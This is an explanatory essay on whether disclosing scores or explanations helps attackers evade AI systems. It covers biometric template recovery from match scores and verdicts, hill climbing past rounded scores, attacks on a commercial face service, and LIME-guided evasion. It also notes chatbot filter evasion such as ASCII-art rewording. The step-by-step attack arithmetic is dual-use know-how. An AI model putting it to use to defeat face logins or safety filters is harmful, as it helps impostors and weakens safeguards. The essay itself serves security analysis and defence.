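# Does explaining AI decisions to users help attackers evade them?

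## What explaining a decision reveals

AI systems now routinely decide whom to let in and what to allow. For example, a banking app compares the face in front of the camera with the one on record, and a chatbot's safety filter, which is a model or set of rules, blocks harmful requests and answers. When one of these systems refuses someone, its operator can either withhold the reason or give an explanation, which here means any information, beyond the decision itself, about why the system made it. An honest person can use the explanation to fix the problem, but an attacker can use it to evade the system, which is one reason companies withhold explanations.

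When a bank customer's face login fails, she needs to know whether to switch on a lamp, take off her sunglasses or replace the ten-year-old photo the bank holds. An impostor who holds a picture of her up to the camera sees the same message she would. He learns little from "too dark" except to take a better picture, but if the message is "your face scored 71 and needs 80", he can try a second photo and see whether the score goes up.

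A researcher might ask a chatbot how a nerve agent affects the body and get a refusal. He needs to know whether the subject, a phrase in his question or a document he pasted in triggered the filter before he can rephrase, appeal or look elsewhere. Someone who wants a weapon recipe would learn from the same explanation which part of a request to disguise.

The argument for explaining AI decisions is that people should be able to understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out these aims in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and in some settings the law requires reasons anyway. But people who know why a system refuses can game it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), weighs these concerns according to what the AI is for. In *Benefits and risks*, a guidance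 page now under review, the ICO accepts a stronger need to withhold reasons where AI is used to detect wrongdoing such as fraud, and sees relatively little risk elsewhere. It asks organisations to start from openness, work back to what they need to withhold, and document why. Face logins and safety filters fit this approach badly because they exist to stop wrongdoers but also refuse honest people who could fix the problem if they knew what it was.

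### Evasion, queries and the decision boundary

Evasion means changing an input so that a system wrongly accepts it or fails to block it. Much of the research concerns changes too small for a person to notice, but attackers outside the laboratory have mostly used cruder methods. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that ID.me, a service that US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another case, researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped,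 masked or blurred images instead of computing what to change. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers had an explanation of the system's decisions to work from.

A query is an input that someone submits to a system to see its answer. The decision boundary separates the inputs a system accepts from those it rejects. For a lender that looks only at income, the boundary is a single number. For face images with thousands of pixels, it is a surface in thousands of dimensions. An attacker needs only one point on the far side that still serves his purpose, such as a picture he can present or a request that still gets him the recipe.

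Security researchers also sort attackers by what they know at the start. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

### The forms of disclosure

A bare verdict reveals only the outcome, such as "accept" or "reject". Everything else in the table is a form of explanation. The messages are invented and listed roughly in order of increasing detail.

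| Form | Face login | Chatbot filter |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: the bare outcome | "Not recognised." | "Request blocked." |
| Score: a number showing how close the input came to being accepted or blocked | "Match 71. You need 80." | "Risk 0.83. The limit is 0.80." |
| Category label: the type of problem | "Poor image quality." | "Blocked: weapons." |
| Feature attribution: how much each part of the input counted towards the decision | A heatmap of the face, brightest around the eyes | The request with its most influential words shaded |
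| Counterfactual explanation: what change to the input would have changed the decision | "Without the sunglasses, you would have matched." | "Without the last sentence, the request would have gone through." |
| Written reason: an account in ordinary language | "Your glasses hid your eyes, so we could not compare them with your photo." | "You asked how to produce a toxic gas. We do not help with that, even for research." |

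The ranking changes if the reader is a program. A score may be the most useful item in the table for a program, though a person can do little with knowing that she fell nine points short. The program alters the input slightly, checks whether the score moved the right way, keeps the change if it did, and repeats. With verdicts alone, most small changes produce no visible difference, so the program has to find the decision boundary and then follow it. NIST treats these as separate classes of attack, score-based and decision-based, and calls the verdict-only setting more restrictive for attackers.

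A feature attribution shows which feature to change, but not necessarily how to change it. A counterfactual explanation shows both. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have got him the loan. The applicant can use that figure as a target, and so can anyone who plans to forge a payslip. The forger also learns one point on the accepting side of the decision boundary, which he would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

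All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually caused the decision, but many explanations give only a plausible reason. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested LIME, a popular tool that builds a simple approximation of a model around one decision. They took the conditions that LIME gave for refusals in a set of credit applications and applied them to other applicants as if they were the lender's rules. The conditions had a false positive rate of almost 20 per cent, wrongly predicting refusal for people whom the model would have accepted. A wrong reason wastes an honest applicant's time and may also waste an attacker's, but this is not a reliable defence, because an approximation can still point roughly towards the decision boundary.

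### The general rule, the model and the single decision

Arguments about transparency often run together three different acts: publishing the general rule, publishing the model and explaining one decision.

The general rule is what the operator wants the system to do. A bank can announce that faces must be uncovered, and a chatbot company can announce that it does not help people make weapons. Announcing the rule reveals what the operator is trying to stop, but not which inputs a trained model actually rejects. Evasion is possible because the two often differ.

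Publishing the model helps an attacker far more than explaining a decision does. With its internal weights, an attacker can run the system on their own computer, try as many inputs as they like and search for a weak spot without the operator seeing a query. An ordinary user gains almost nothing from the weights, because even a very small neural network has too many to make sense of. The one Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades had 941.

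Explaining one decision requires neither. The sentence about the £45,000 income doesn't describe how the lender's model works inside, and Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations partly for that reason. They present these explanations as deliberately minimal, giving just enough information to alter the outcome.

One truthful reason can reveal more than one decision. Suppose a lender refuses everybody with an income below $5,000. Giving that reason to one applicant reveals the result for every other applicant below the line. Zhong and colleagues try to limit this by adding conditions that happen to be true of the applicant, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits the longer description does get refused, so the explanation is still faithful by their definition. In tests on three credit datasets, with attackers who could send 2,000 queries, a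 copy of the model built using these padded reasons was sometimes no better than one built without any reasons. But padding can mislead honest applicants. A 20-year-old could easily conclude from the padded reason that turning 21 would help, when the lender would still refuse them because of their income.

In the extreme case, explaining a single decision amounts to publishing the model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, give the example of models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. One kind of feature attribution, the gradient, gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. In these models those rates are the weights, so a single explanation exposes all of them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore distinguish what the attacker knows about the model from what the system returns to him.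 A company can guard its model closely and still reveal most of it through its explanations.

### How much an explanation adds to a verdict

Even without an explanation, a decision gives an attacker information. Each one shows whether a particular input gets through, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the system and practise on that. Zhong and colleagues concede that no defence fully protects a model against somebody with enough queries, even if the model never explains its decisions. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Withholding explanations doesn't always keep attackers from getting them, because some attackers work out their own feature attributions from the system's ordinary answers, as Oksuz and colleagues found in several of the studies they reviewed.

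So the useful question is how much an explanation adds. Oksuz and colleagues write this as a difference, which they call marginal leakage:

Δ = M(attack with answers and explanations) − M(attack with answers only)

M is any measure of the attack's success, and both attacks must have the same background knowledge and use the same number of queries. For evasion, the advantage can be fewer queries for the same success rate, a higher success rate for the same number of queries, or less time, which matters most when a person does the work by hand.

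In one experiment from the review, researchers copied a model that recognises handwritten digits. The copy reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only verdicts. The researchers were attacking the model's secrecy, which is the review's subject along with privacy, so the hundredfold reduction in queries does not carry over to evasion. A raw gradient also reveals much more than anything a bank would put on a login screen.

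Many published attacks don't show how much explanations help, because the researchers improved the method and added explanations in the same step. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack, designed to reveal whose data had been used to train a model, that did well with explanations. A version without them also improved substantially on older attacks, so part of the gain came from the new procedure. Measuring how much explanations contribute requires comparing the attack's success rate with that of the same attack run without them.

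How much an attacker gains from needing fewer queries depends on the limits he faces. If a login locks after five failures, cutting the attack from 1,000 queries to 100 doesn't help an impostor with one account to try, but cutting it to four lets him in. Someone who already has a copy of the model has no query limit and gains little from either reduction. But operators can't rely on counting attempts, because an attacker may spread his queries over many identities, and the fewer he needs, the more he looks like an ordinary user.

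### Who can use the explanation

A human-meaningful concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "beard" or "asks for a weapon recipe". A decision depends on such a concept when changing it changes the outcome. If a customer is told that a face login failed because of sunglasses, they can take them off. An attacker can also use this kind of reason without any technical skill.

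Many AI decisions may not work this way. NIST suggests that evasion may be so widespread because image models rely on features "not aligned with human perception". A similar problem occurs with text. NIST cites a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the word appeared as a picture made of keyboard characters. The request still meant the same thing, so the safeguard wasn't responding to meaning alone.

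The link between the honest user's explanation and the attacker's tool is closest in the mathematics. To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues start from the original input x and search for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's output for the altered input, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term penalises any difference between the two. The second, d, measures how much the altered input differs from the original. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. An attacker looking for the smallest change that fools an image classifier runs essentially the same search, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

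Counterfactual explanations and attacks differ in their choice of the distance measure, d. A distance that favours changing few things produces advice such as "earn £15,000 more". The distances common in attacks on images favour tiny changes to many pixels, so the altered picture looks the same to a person. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations for such data.

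A face system could therefore produce a true and exact counterfactual explanation that a customer could not act on but a program could apply at once. Such an explanation would help attackers without helping customers. This is not inevitable, because numbers that mean nothing to people can also be useless to programs. Oksuz and colleagues report that one method used explanations ranking named medical features to copy a simple model of breast cancer data with high similarity in 100 queries. They also report that the method failed on images because pixel-by-pixel explanations gave it too little information.

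## Match scores in fingerprint and face recognition

The oldest evidence on whether disclosure helps attackers comes from fingerprint and face recognition, where the disclosed information is a single number. When a customer enrols, the system turns her fingerprint or photo into a template, the list of numbers it stores to represent her. A fingerprint template usually records where the ridges end or fork and which way they run. A modern face template comes from a neural network called a feature extractor and often has 512 numbers. A person can't interpret these numbers, but two photos of the same face produce more similar lists than photos of different faces do.

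At each login, the system makes a template from the new image and compares it with the stored one to produce a score. Some systems measure similarity, so a higher score means a closer match, while others measure distance, so a lower score does. The system accepts the person if the score passes a threshold, which determines the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a product in which a threshold of 3 gives an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and a threshold of 4 gives 1 in 10,000. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate customers.

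An attacker who sees match scores doesn't need to read the template to reconstruct a face or fingerprint. Many vendors used to claim that nobody could turn a template back into either one, because a template is much smaller than the image and its format is a trade secret.

### Hill climbing

In 1999 Colin Soutar and two colleagues described an attack that works from the score alone. As Adler (2004) explains in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, the attacker starts with a picture of some face, makes small changes, and keeps only those that improve the score, until the system accepts the picture as the customer's. The method is called hill climbing because each improvement is like a step uphill.

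An attacker who can see match scores doesn't have to understand how the matcher works. In slides for the same work, Adler reported attacks on three commercial face recognition products. All of them produced pictures that matched the target at over 99.9 per cent confidence, where confidence means the probability that two images with that score show the same person. The pictures didn't look much like the originals, so people would have been harder to fool.

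*Hill-climbing and brute-force attacks on biometric systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) applies the same approach to fingerprints. It describes a program that sends random templates to a fingerprint matcher and keeps altering them until the score passes the threshold. The method is not specific to biometrics, so an attacker could also try it on a chatbot filter that returns a risk score.

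### Rounding the score

The industry's answer was to round the scores. The BioAPI Consortium, a group of more than 90 organisations, recommended this in its common programming standard for biometric products. The consortium knew the attack well, because Soutar chaired one of its work groups, according to American City & County's *Biometric Standards Pave The Way For Greater Implementation*. If a system reports only rounded scores, most small changes to a picture do not alter the reported score, so the attacker usually cannot tell whether a change helped. The Open Group, a standards body that built its own specification on the BioAPI text, claimed that rounding "eliminates this method of attack", and added that the necessary degree of rounding depends on the type of biometric and the algorithm.

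Adler tested the advice on a commercial face recognition package. He picked five target faces at random from a NIST collection of police photographs and attacked each at three levels of rounding. The finest step, 0.001, amounted to no rounding. At the coarsest, 1.0, one step could change the confidence in a match by up to 10.6 percentage points. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a desktop computer of the time.

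Rounding the match scores slowed the attack but didn't stop it. For a representative face, the starting picture matched the target with a confidence of 0.229. The attack raised this to 0.998 without rounding, 0.997 with the middle rounding step of 0.5, and 0.978 with the coarsest step. Even with the coarsest step, the final confidence was above 0.95 for all five faces.

Rounded match scores can hide small improvements to an image, but Adler found a way to detect them. Face matchers add up evidence from different parts of the face, so he added random noise to one quarter of the image until the rounded score was just about to change. A small improvement in the opposite quarter was then enough to change the score, so he could see which changes helped. Once he had found a good change, he removed the noise.

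His conclusion that rounding "does not protect" against the attack is a little stronger than his results. He reported that, with the coarsest rounding, the finished picture could not have passed as the target on a system with an FMR of 1 per cent. He expected longer runs and a better procedure to improve on that, but he didn't show it. Coarse rounding also makes the scores less useful to other software. For example, a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint may need to combine the two scores. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2010), an amendment to the BioAPI standard, added support for this because the existing way of reporting scores was generally unsuitable.

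A verdict is a match score rounded to two values, "accept" and "reject". An attacker who can exploit inputs near the point where a rounded score changes may therefore be able to do the same near the threshold between the two verdicts.

### Recovering a template from scores

Some biometric systems now encrypt the stored template and compare faces without decrypting it. The first generation returned a match score, while later ones return only whether the face matches. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025) found that an attacker could recover the template from either kind of answer.

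Suppose the score is the squared distance between the submitted template and the stored one. If a template had only two numbers, it would be a point on a map, and one score would place the stored template somewhere on a circle around the submitted one. A second score would usually leave two possible positions, and a third would leave one, provided that the three submitted points aren't in a straight line. The same arithmetic applies to a template of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space of 512 dimensions.

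Say the hidden point is (a, b) and the attacker submits (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The system returns 25, 65 and 45. The first two answers mean that

a² + b² = 25

(a − 10)² + b² = 65

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the squares and leaves 100 − 20a = 40, so a is 3. The third answer gives b = 4 in the same way. With d numbers in the template, d + 1 scores yield d such equations, enough to solve for all d numbers. A template of 512 numbers therefore takes 513 queries. Other systems use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two templates. Their scores give simple equations without subtraction, so 512 queries are enough.

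This method lets the attacker choose every query in advance, whereas hill climbing needs a series of ever better guesses. None of the queries has to resemble the customer.

Rahimi and colleagues tested the attack on 300 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of 13,233 photographs, using two common feature extractors, ArcFace and FaceNet. After 513 queries, the squared distance between the recovered template and the real one was at most 1.7 × 10⁻²⁶, which is effectively zero. Hill climbing was much less exact, with an average error of about 0.33 after 4,000 queries. That would still usually have been enough to get in, because at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 the ArcFace system accepted anything within 1.18 and the FaceNet system anything within 0.967.

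An older encrypted system in the tests added noise to its scores as a side effect of the encryption. The noise prevented exact recovery, leaving average errors of 0.06 to 0.07 on that system's own scale, but the attacker could still get in because the strictest threshold was 0.325.

### Recovering a template from verdicts

An attacker who sees only verdicts doesn't learn any distances. But in a system that measures distance, the accepted templates fill a ball centred on the stored template, and the ball's surface is the decision boundary. On a map, three points on a circle are enough to find its centre. In d dimensions, the attacker needs d + 1 points on the surface to find the stored template.

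The attacker first needs one template that the system accepts. If he tries strangers' faces, finding one takes 1/FMR queries on average. He then moves from that template in a random direction, far enough to be sure of a rejection. The boundary lies between the two points, so he tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. After 20 halvings the gap is about a millionth of its original width, and he treats its midpoint as a point on the boundary.

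Once he has d + 1 such points, he knows that they are all the same distance from the template. He doesn't have to know what that distance is, because it disappears in the same subtraction as before. If P is the number of halvings for each point, the expected total is

1/FMR + P(d + 1)

For d = 512, an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and P = 20, this comes to 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 queries. At an FMR of 1 in 100, it is 10,360. Systems that use cosine similarity accept a cone instead of a ball, so the attack needs one fewer boundary point.

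In the tests, the error was at most 0.00007. For comparison, Rahimi and colleagues averaged all the strangers' templates that the system had wrongly accepted. With the same number of queries, this gave errors of 0.30 or more, because the accepted strangers were not spread evenly around the target. The recovery took less than two seconds of computing, but the team calculated the verdicts without running the full encrypted process, which would have been slower.

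In the formula, an attacker who sees only verdicts needs P queries to find each boundary point, which he uses in place of a single score. With 20 halvings, one score is therefore equivalent to about 20 verdicts. He also has to find an accepted template before he can start searching for the boundary, which the score attack doesn't require.

Scores save an attacker fewer queries if he only needs to get in. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who works from verdicts finds his first accepted template after about 1,000 queries, and the other 10,260 queries don't help him get in. With scores, he could recover the whole template in 513 queries, roughly half as many as he needs to get in using verdicts. The saving grows as the system becomes stricter. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, finding an accepted template from verdicts takes 10,000 queries on average, while the score attack still takes 513.

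The remaining queries give the attacker a template that he can use elsewhere, and the customer can't change her face as she would a stolen password. Rahimi and colleagues used an existing image generator to turn templates they had recovered from verdicts into face pictures. Nearly all the pictures passed when the same extractor compared them with the photo each template came from. When the comparison used a different photo of the same person and a different extractor, between 34 and 80 per cent passed, depending on the extractor and the threshold.

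### Using knowledge of what faces look like

The count of 513 assumes that the hidden template could be any list of 512 numbers. Real faces produce only a small part of those lists, and an attacker who knows which part can use fewer queries. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) measured the reduction in a follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*

In one attack, the attacker had templates of about 10,000 photos of other people and worked out the directions in which those templates varied most. He used these directions as his queries, so that each score gave him as much information as possible. In the other, he had a program that generates realistic faces and used it to search for a face consistent with the answers to his earlier queries. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed to bring the error below 1 per cent of the acceptance threshold, except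 in the first row, which gives the numbers from the formulas.

| What the attacker knows about faces | Queries with scores | Queries with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 513 | 11,260 at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 |
| A program that generates faces | 90 | 2,000 |
| Templates of other people's photos, used to choose queries | 50 | Not applicable |

The last row has no figure for verdicts because an attacker who searches for the boundary in random directions can't choose exactly where to meet it. In the other two rows, an attacker who sees only verdicts needs about 22 times as many queries as one who sees scores. This is close to the comparison that Oksuz and colleagues ask for, since the attacker's knowledge stays the same while the disclosure changes. Knowing about faces lets both attacks succeed with fewer queries, but the attack that uses verdicts still needs many more than the one that uses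 scores.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that the attacker has the same feature extractor as the system he attacks. The face generator worked directly with that extractor. Rahimi and colleagues leave the case of a different extractor to future work, along with fingerprints, irises and voices.

### Access and attempt limits

An ordinary customer couldn't carry out these attacks at a login screen, because they require controlling the camera or breaking into the connection behind it. The customer shows her face to the camera and the system computes the template, while the attacker in both papers submits any list of numbers he likes, including lists that no face would produce. Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2020), in *Reversing the Irreversible*, a survey of methods for rebuilding faces, fingerprints and irises, note that commercial systems also don't always reveal their scores. They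 add that an attacker who has rebuilt a face or fingerprint may be able to make a physical copy and use it on another system's ordinary sensor, without special access.

An attacker also has to be able to keep trying. NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, set upper limits on failed attempts. A face system must include a check for masks, photos and other fakes. If the check meets NIST's requirements, the system must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds after 10 failures in a row. After 100, it must turn off biometric login and offer another method if one is available. The limits are 5 and 50 for a biometric system without such a check. An agency can set lower limits.

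The limits work well against an attacker who sees only verdicts. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes this as a change from 1 in 1,000. At the new rate, someone who tries 100 strangers' faces has about a 1 per cent chance of getting in. Recovering the template would take about 20,260 queries by the formula, and far more than 100 even with a face generator.

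The same limits offer much less protection if the system returns scores. The best score-based attack needed about 50 queries, which would be within the 100 failures allowed for a face system and could take about 20 minutes with the delays.

How a system counts attempts also matters. NIST limits consecutive failures and recommends resetting the count after a success. An attacker searching for a first accepted template fails on nearly every attempt, so the limit stops him. But when he is halving the gap around a boundary point, about half his attempts should succeed, which keeps resetting the count. Stopping him at that stage would require a limit on all attempts or a check for suspicious patterns. Rahimi and colleagues suggest strict query limits, detection of boundary searches, and random changes to the answers or the threshold, but they didn't test any of these defences.

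Other parts of the guidelines make the attack harder to begin. NIST recommends checking that the camera and the device behind it are genuine, to help detect someone feeding in data. It also recommends doing the comparison on the customer's own device, such as a phone, because a central server gives an attacker access to many people at once. And it allows biometrics only together with a physical device, so matching someone's face would not be enough by itself. An impostor trying to unlock someone else's phone is in close to the weakest position an attacker can have, because he sees only whether each attempt succeeds, has few attempts and can't easily bypass the camera.

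### Face services that return scores

Companies can rent face recognition instead of building it, and these services usually return a score. Amazon's Rekognition compares two pictures and reports a confidence from 0 to 100. The company using it chooses the threshold, which is 80 by default. Amazon recommends 99 or higher for law enforcement.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, attacked Rekognition with 100 queries per person. They submitted ordinary image files instead of lists of numbers. They knew nothing about Amazon's extractor, so they used a publicly available one as a substitute. This works because two faces that lie close together in one well-trained face model tend to lie close together in another. As in the attack by Rahimi and colleagues, each score supplies an equation about the hidden template. Solving these equations gives an estimate of the template,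 which a second program turns into a picture of a face.

The approach comes from a study presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Using 100 queries and the same photo collection as Rahimi and colleagues, the attack produced pictures that passed as the target 27 per cent of the time at a threshold of 80 and 13.9 per cent at 90. Earlier score attacks needed 4,000 to 300,000 queries. When Kim and colleagues repeated the 100-query attack on a newer version of Rekognition, it succeeded only 0.33 per cent of the time at a threshold of 99. A company could reasonably have concluded that a threshold of 99 made it safe to return scores.

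Their improved version succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time at that setting. Choosing queries along the directions in which faces vary most, much as Rahimi and colleagues did, raised the success rate from 0.33 to 46.7 per cent. Correcting for differences between the two extractors raised it to 56.1 per cent, and a better program for drawing the face accounted for the remaining gain. On two other photo collections, the full attack succeeded 95.2 and 96.9 per cent of the time. The number of queries stayed at 100 throughout, and Amazon's service disclosed no more information than it did under the weaker attack, so scores that seem safe to disclose under one attack may not be safe under a later one.

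Rekognition's FMR at a threshold of 99 isn't public, so it is hard to say how an attacker without scores would have done. Kim and colleagues also tested three openly available models with thresholds set for an FMR of one in a million. Their attack succeeded 32.6 to 89.3 per cent of the time. An attacker who saw only verdicts and had 100 tries with strangers' faces would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. Nearly all of the attack's success on those models therefore depends on seeing the score.

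Kim and colleagues sent their pictures straight to the service and didn't attack any company's live login. They didn't test whether a printed picture or one on a screen would get past a camera and a check for fakes. The generated faces don't look like the targets to a person, although some scored higher than a second genuine photo of the target. A human guard comparing the two faces might well notice the mismatch.

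One possible defence is to train a face model to arrange faces more differently from public models. The attack succeeded only 0.13 per cent of the time against one such model. But the attacker still used the same public extractor as a substitute for the model, and a closer match might succeed more often. The simplest defence Kim and colleagues suggest is to hide the score, though employees and developers who can read the service's raw answers would still see it.

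Customers lose very little if a bank hides the match score from them. The bank receives the score from the face recognition service and can decide what appears on the login screen. It can still show "too dark", because the software can detect that from the new photo alone, so the message doesn't reveal anything about the customer's template to an impostor.

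## Feature explanations used against face recognition

A bank that hides its match scores could still show customers a feature attribution, such as a heatmap. Even if it doesn't, an attacker can make his own by running an explanation tool on an imitation of the bank's model. In the research so far, attackers have mostly used explanations they make themselves to get past a system, and explanations the system supplies to copy the model or rebuild somebody's photo.

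### How LIME explains a decision

Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It can explain a decision by almost any model because it needs only the model's outputs.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each with some features removed. With a photo, it might blank out the eyes in one copy and the chin and left cheek in another. It runs every copy through the model and records the results. If the model usually rejects the copies without eyes but still accepts the ones without a chin, the eyes matter more to this decision than the chin does.

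To put numbers on this, LIME fits a much simpler model, g, to the answers of the real model, f. The simple model gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. LIME chooses the weights that make this sum, taken over all the altered copies x′, as small as possible:

Σ π(x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))²

The second bracket is the gap between the two models' answers. The factor π(x′) makes copies that resemble the original input count for more. The explanation is the list of weights, which are positive for features that pushed towards the answer and negative for features that pushed against it.

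LIME's simple model only has to match the real one near a single input, and it may not match well even there. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, warn that LIME's weighted sum can fit complex models poorly and that its explanations vary from run to run. LIME also has to query the real model on many altered copies of the input, so it is awkward to use on a login that counts attempts. An attacker who runs LIME on his own imitation of the model can make as many queries as he likes.

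### Attacking a login that answers only yes or no

Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, tested an attack that used feature explanations on face logins that returned only their decisions. The attacker had his own account and knew the usernames of 15 of the 50 enrolled users, but had no pictures of them.

The attacker submitted his own photos, which the login accepted, and distorted versions, which it eventually refused. He used the results to train a small model to imitate the login, then used LIME to identify the features that contributed most to a refusal by that model. He changed those features, submitted the new picture under someone else's username, and kept trying until the login let him in.

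The imitation was often poor, with accuracy ranging from 30 to 80 per cent, when guessing would be right about half the time. LIME explained the imitation, so its explanations could describe the imitation correctly and still be wrong about the login.

The attacker had trained the imitation on pictures of himself, so it also contained no information about any particular victim. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that he can't choose whom to impersonate. He gets in as whichever user the login system matches to his altered picture. The attack is of little use to a thief who wants one customer's account, but it could help someone who wants to act inside a system under another person's name.

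The photos came from a public collection with 15 pictures of each of the 50 people. The logins used FaceNet, one of the feature extractors from the template attacks, followed by one of three common classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network or a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The attackers altered their photos by changing pixels or using an image generator. The generator reduced a face to a short list of numbers, and altering those numbers produced a different but natural-looking face.

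Garcia and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service, and a login that recognises computers by the timing of their USB connections. The table shows how many attackers got in as at least one other user. The paper gives percentages for the face tests, which all correspond to whole numbers out of 15. The table's counts for those tests therefore assume 15 people played the attacker.

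| Login | What the attackers altered | Got in without LIME | Got in with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Pixels | 6 of 15 (40%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Neural network | Pixels | 9 of 15 (60%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Random forest | Pixels | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Support vector machine | Generated faces | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Neural network | Generated faces | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
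| Random forest | Generated faces | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Face++ | Generated faces | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Computer login | USB timings | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

LIME made a large difference in only two rows. The rise from 53 to 60 per cent on Face++ came from one extra attacker, and the fall from 71 to 57 per cent on the computer login came from one fewer. Garcia and colleagues suggest that LIME works better on inputs with many features, such as a full picture, than on short lists such as the USB timings or the generator's numbers.

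Even the two large gains are uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, the probability of a gap at least that large if LIME made no difference is about 6 per cent for the support vector machine and 21 per cent for the neural network. These figures are rough because the same people probably played the attacker with and without LIME. The paper's text also gives 87 per cent for the support vector machine without LIME, while its results table gives 40. This is probably a slip, since the table has 87 per cent for a different attack on that login, but if the text were right, LIME would have made the attack slightly less effective.

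Some of the improvement may have come from the imitation rather than the explanations, because the attackers without LIME used only the distorted pictures and didn't train an imitation.

LIME didn't clearly reduce the number of queries either. Successful attackers averaged 115 queries with LIME and 130 without it on the support vector machine, and 155 with it and 164 without it on Face++. On the computer login, they needed more queries with LIME (133) than without it (112). The standard deviations were between 26 and 48 queries, so the ranges overlapped heavily.

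### How weak the logins were

When attackers submitted random pixels to the same logins, 13 of 15 got past the support vector machine and 14 of 15 got past the neural network, after averages of only 22 and 13 queries. Both results were better than those of the attack with LIME. But nearly all the attackers using random pixels got in as the same victim, apparently because the models assigned any strange image to that person's category. The other attacks, with and without LIME, reached a wider range of victims, which Garcia and colleagues consider more useful because an attacker may not know the one vulnerable username.

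The classifiers were easy to fool this way because they assigned every picture to one of the enrolled people and had no category for anything else. A bank's login usually compares the new face with one customer's template instead, and random pixels never got past Face++.

Garcia and colleagues then trained the classifiers to recognise random pixels as a separate category. This stopped all the random pictures and reduced the pixel attack's successes against the support vector machine to 1 attacker in 15 without LIME and 4 in 15 with it. All 15 attackers still succeeded with the pixel attack against the random forest. When the training also included computer-generated fakes, successes in the generated-face attack rose from 8 to 14 with LIME against the neural network, but fell from 5 to 3 against the support vector machine.

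None of these logins gave explanations, so withholding them did not stop the method. Limiting failed attempts on each account might not stop it either, because the attacker does part of the work on his own account and spreads the rest over the usernames he knows. Garcia and colleagues didn't test a login that gave explanations, so their experiment doesn't show how much more the attacker could have done with one.

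Later work on face recognition also relies on models that attackers can study for themselves. *Adv-TGD* (2026) describes an impersonation method that combines the positions of facial features with gradients from face recognition models to find the regions that matter most to identity, then alters those regions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes training varied versions of a substitute model so that a picture that fools them is more likely to fool an unfamiliar system. Neither paper repeats the comparison with and without LIME, and no larger replication seems to have appeared.

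### Choosing better changes in malware and images

Amich and Eshete made a clearer comparison by attacking seven malware detectors and one model that recognises handwritten digits. They first changed features until the model gave the wrong answer or the attempt failed. Then they repeated the attack, using LIME for the malware and SHAP, a related tool, for the digits to find and change only the features that had been pushing the model towards the right answer.

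Without explanations, an average of 36 per cent of the changes made the model more confident of the right answer. Explanations reduced that share by 20 percentage points and raised the share of altered inputs that fooled the model by an average of 13.4 percentage points.

Results varied widely around the average. One malware detector caught 56 per cent of the altered inputs in the first attack but only 27 per cent in the second. Another detector's rate barely changed, from 12.1 to 11.7 per cent. Four of the five detectors that judged programs by their behaviour ended up catching nothing. Amich and Eshete attribute this to the data, which records each feature only as present or absent, so a single change flips it.

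This is better evidence than the face experiment that explanations can improve an evasion attack, because the attackers kept the same basic method and used explanations to choose what to change. But LIME and SHAP require extra queries to the model, so the two attacks did not use the same number of queries. Amich and Eshete also altered lists of features that describe programs, not the programs themselves, and did not show that working malware could have those features.

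### Copying a model from its explanations

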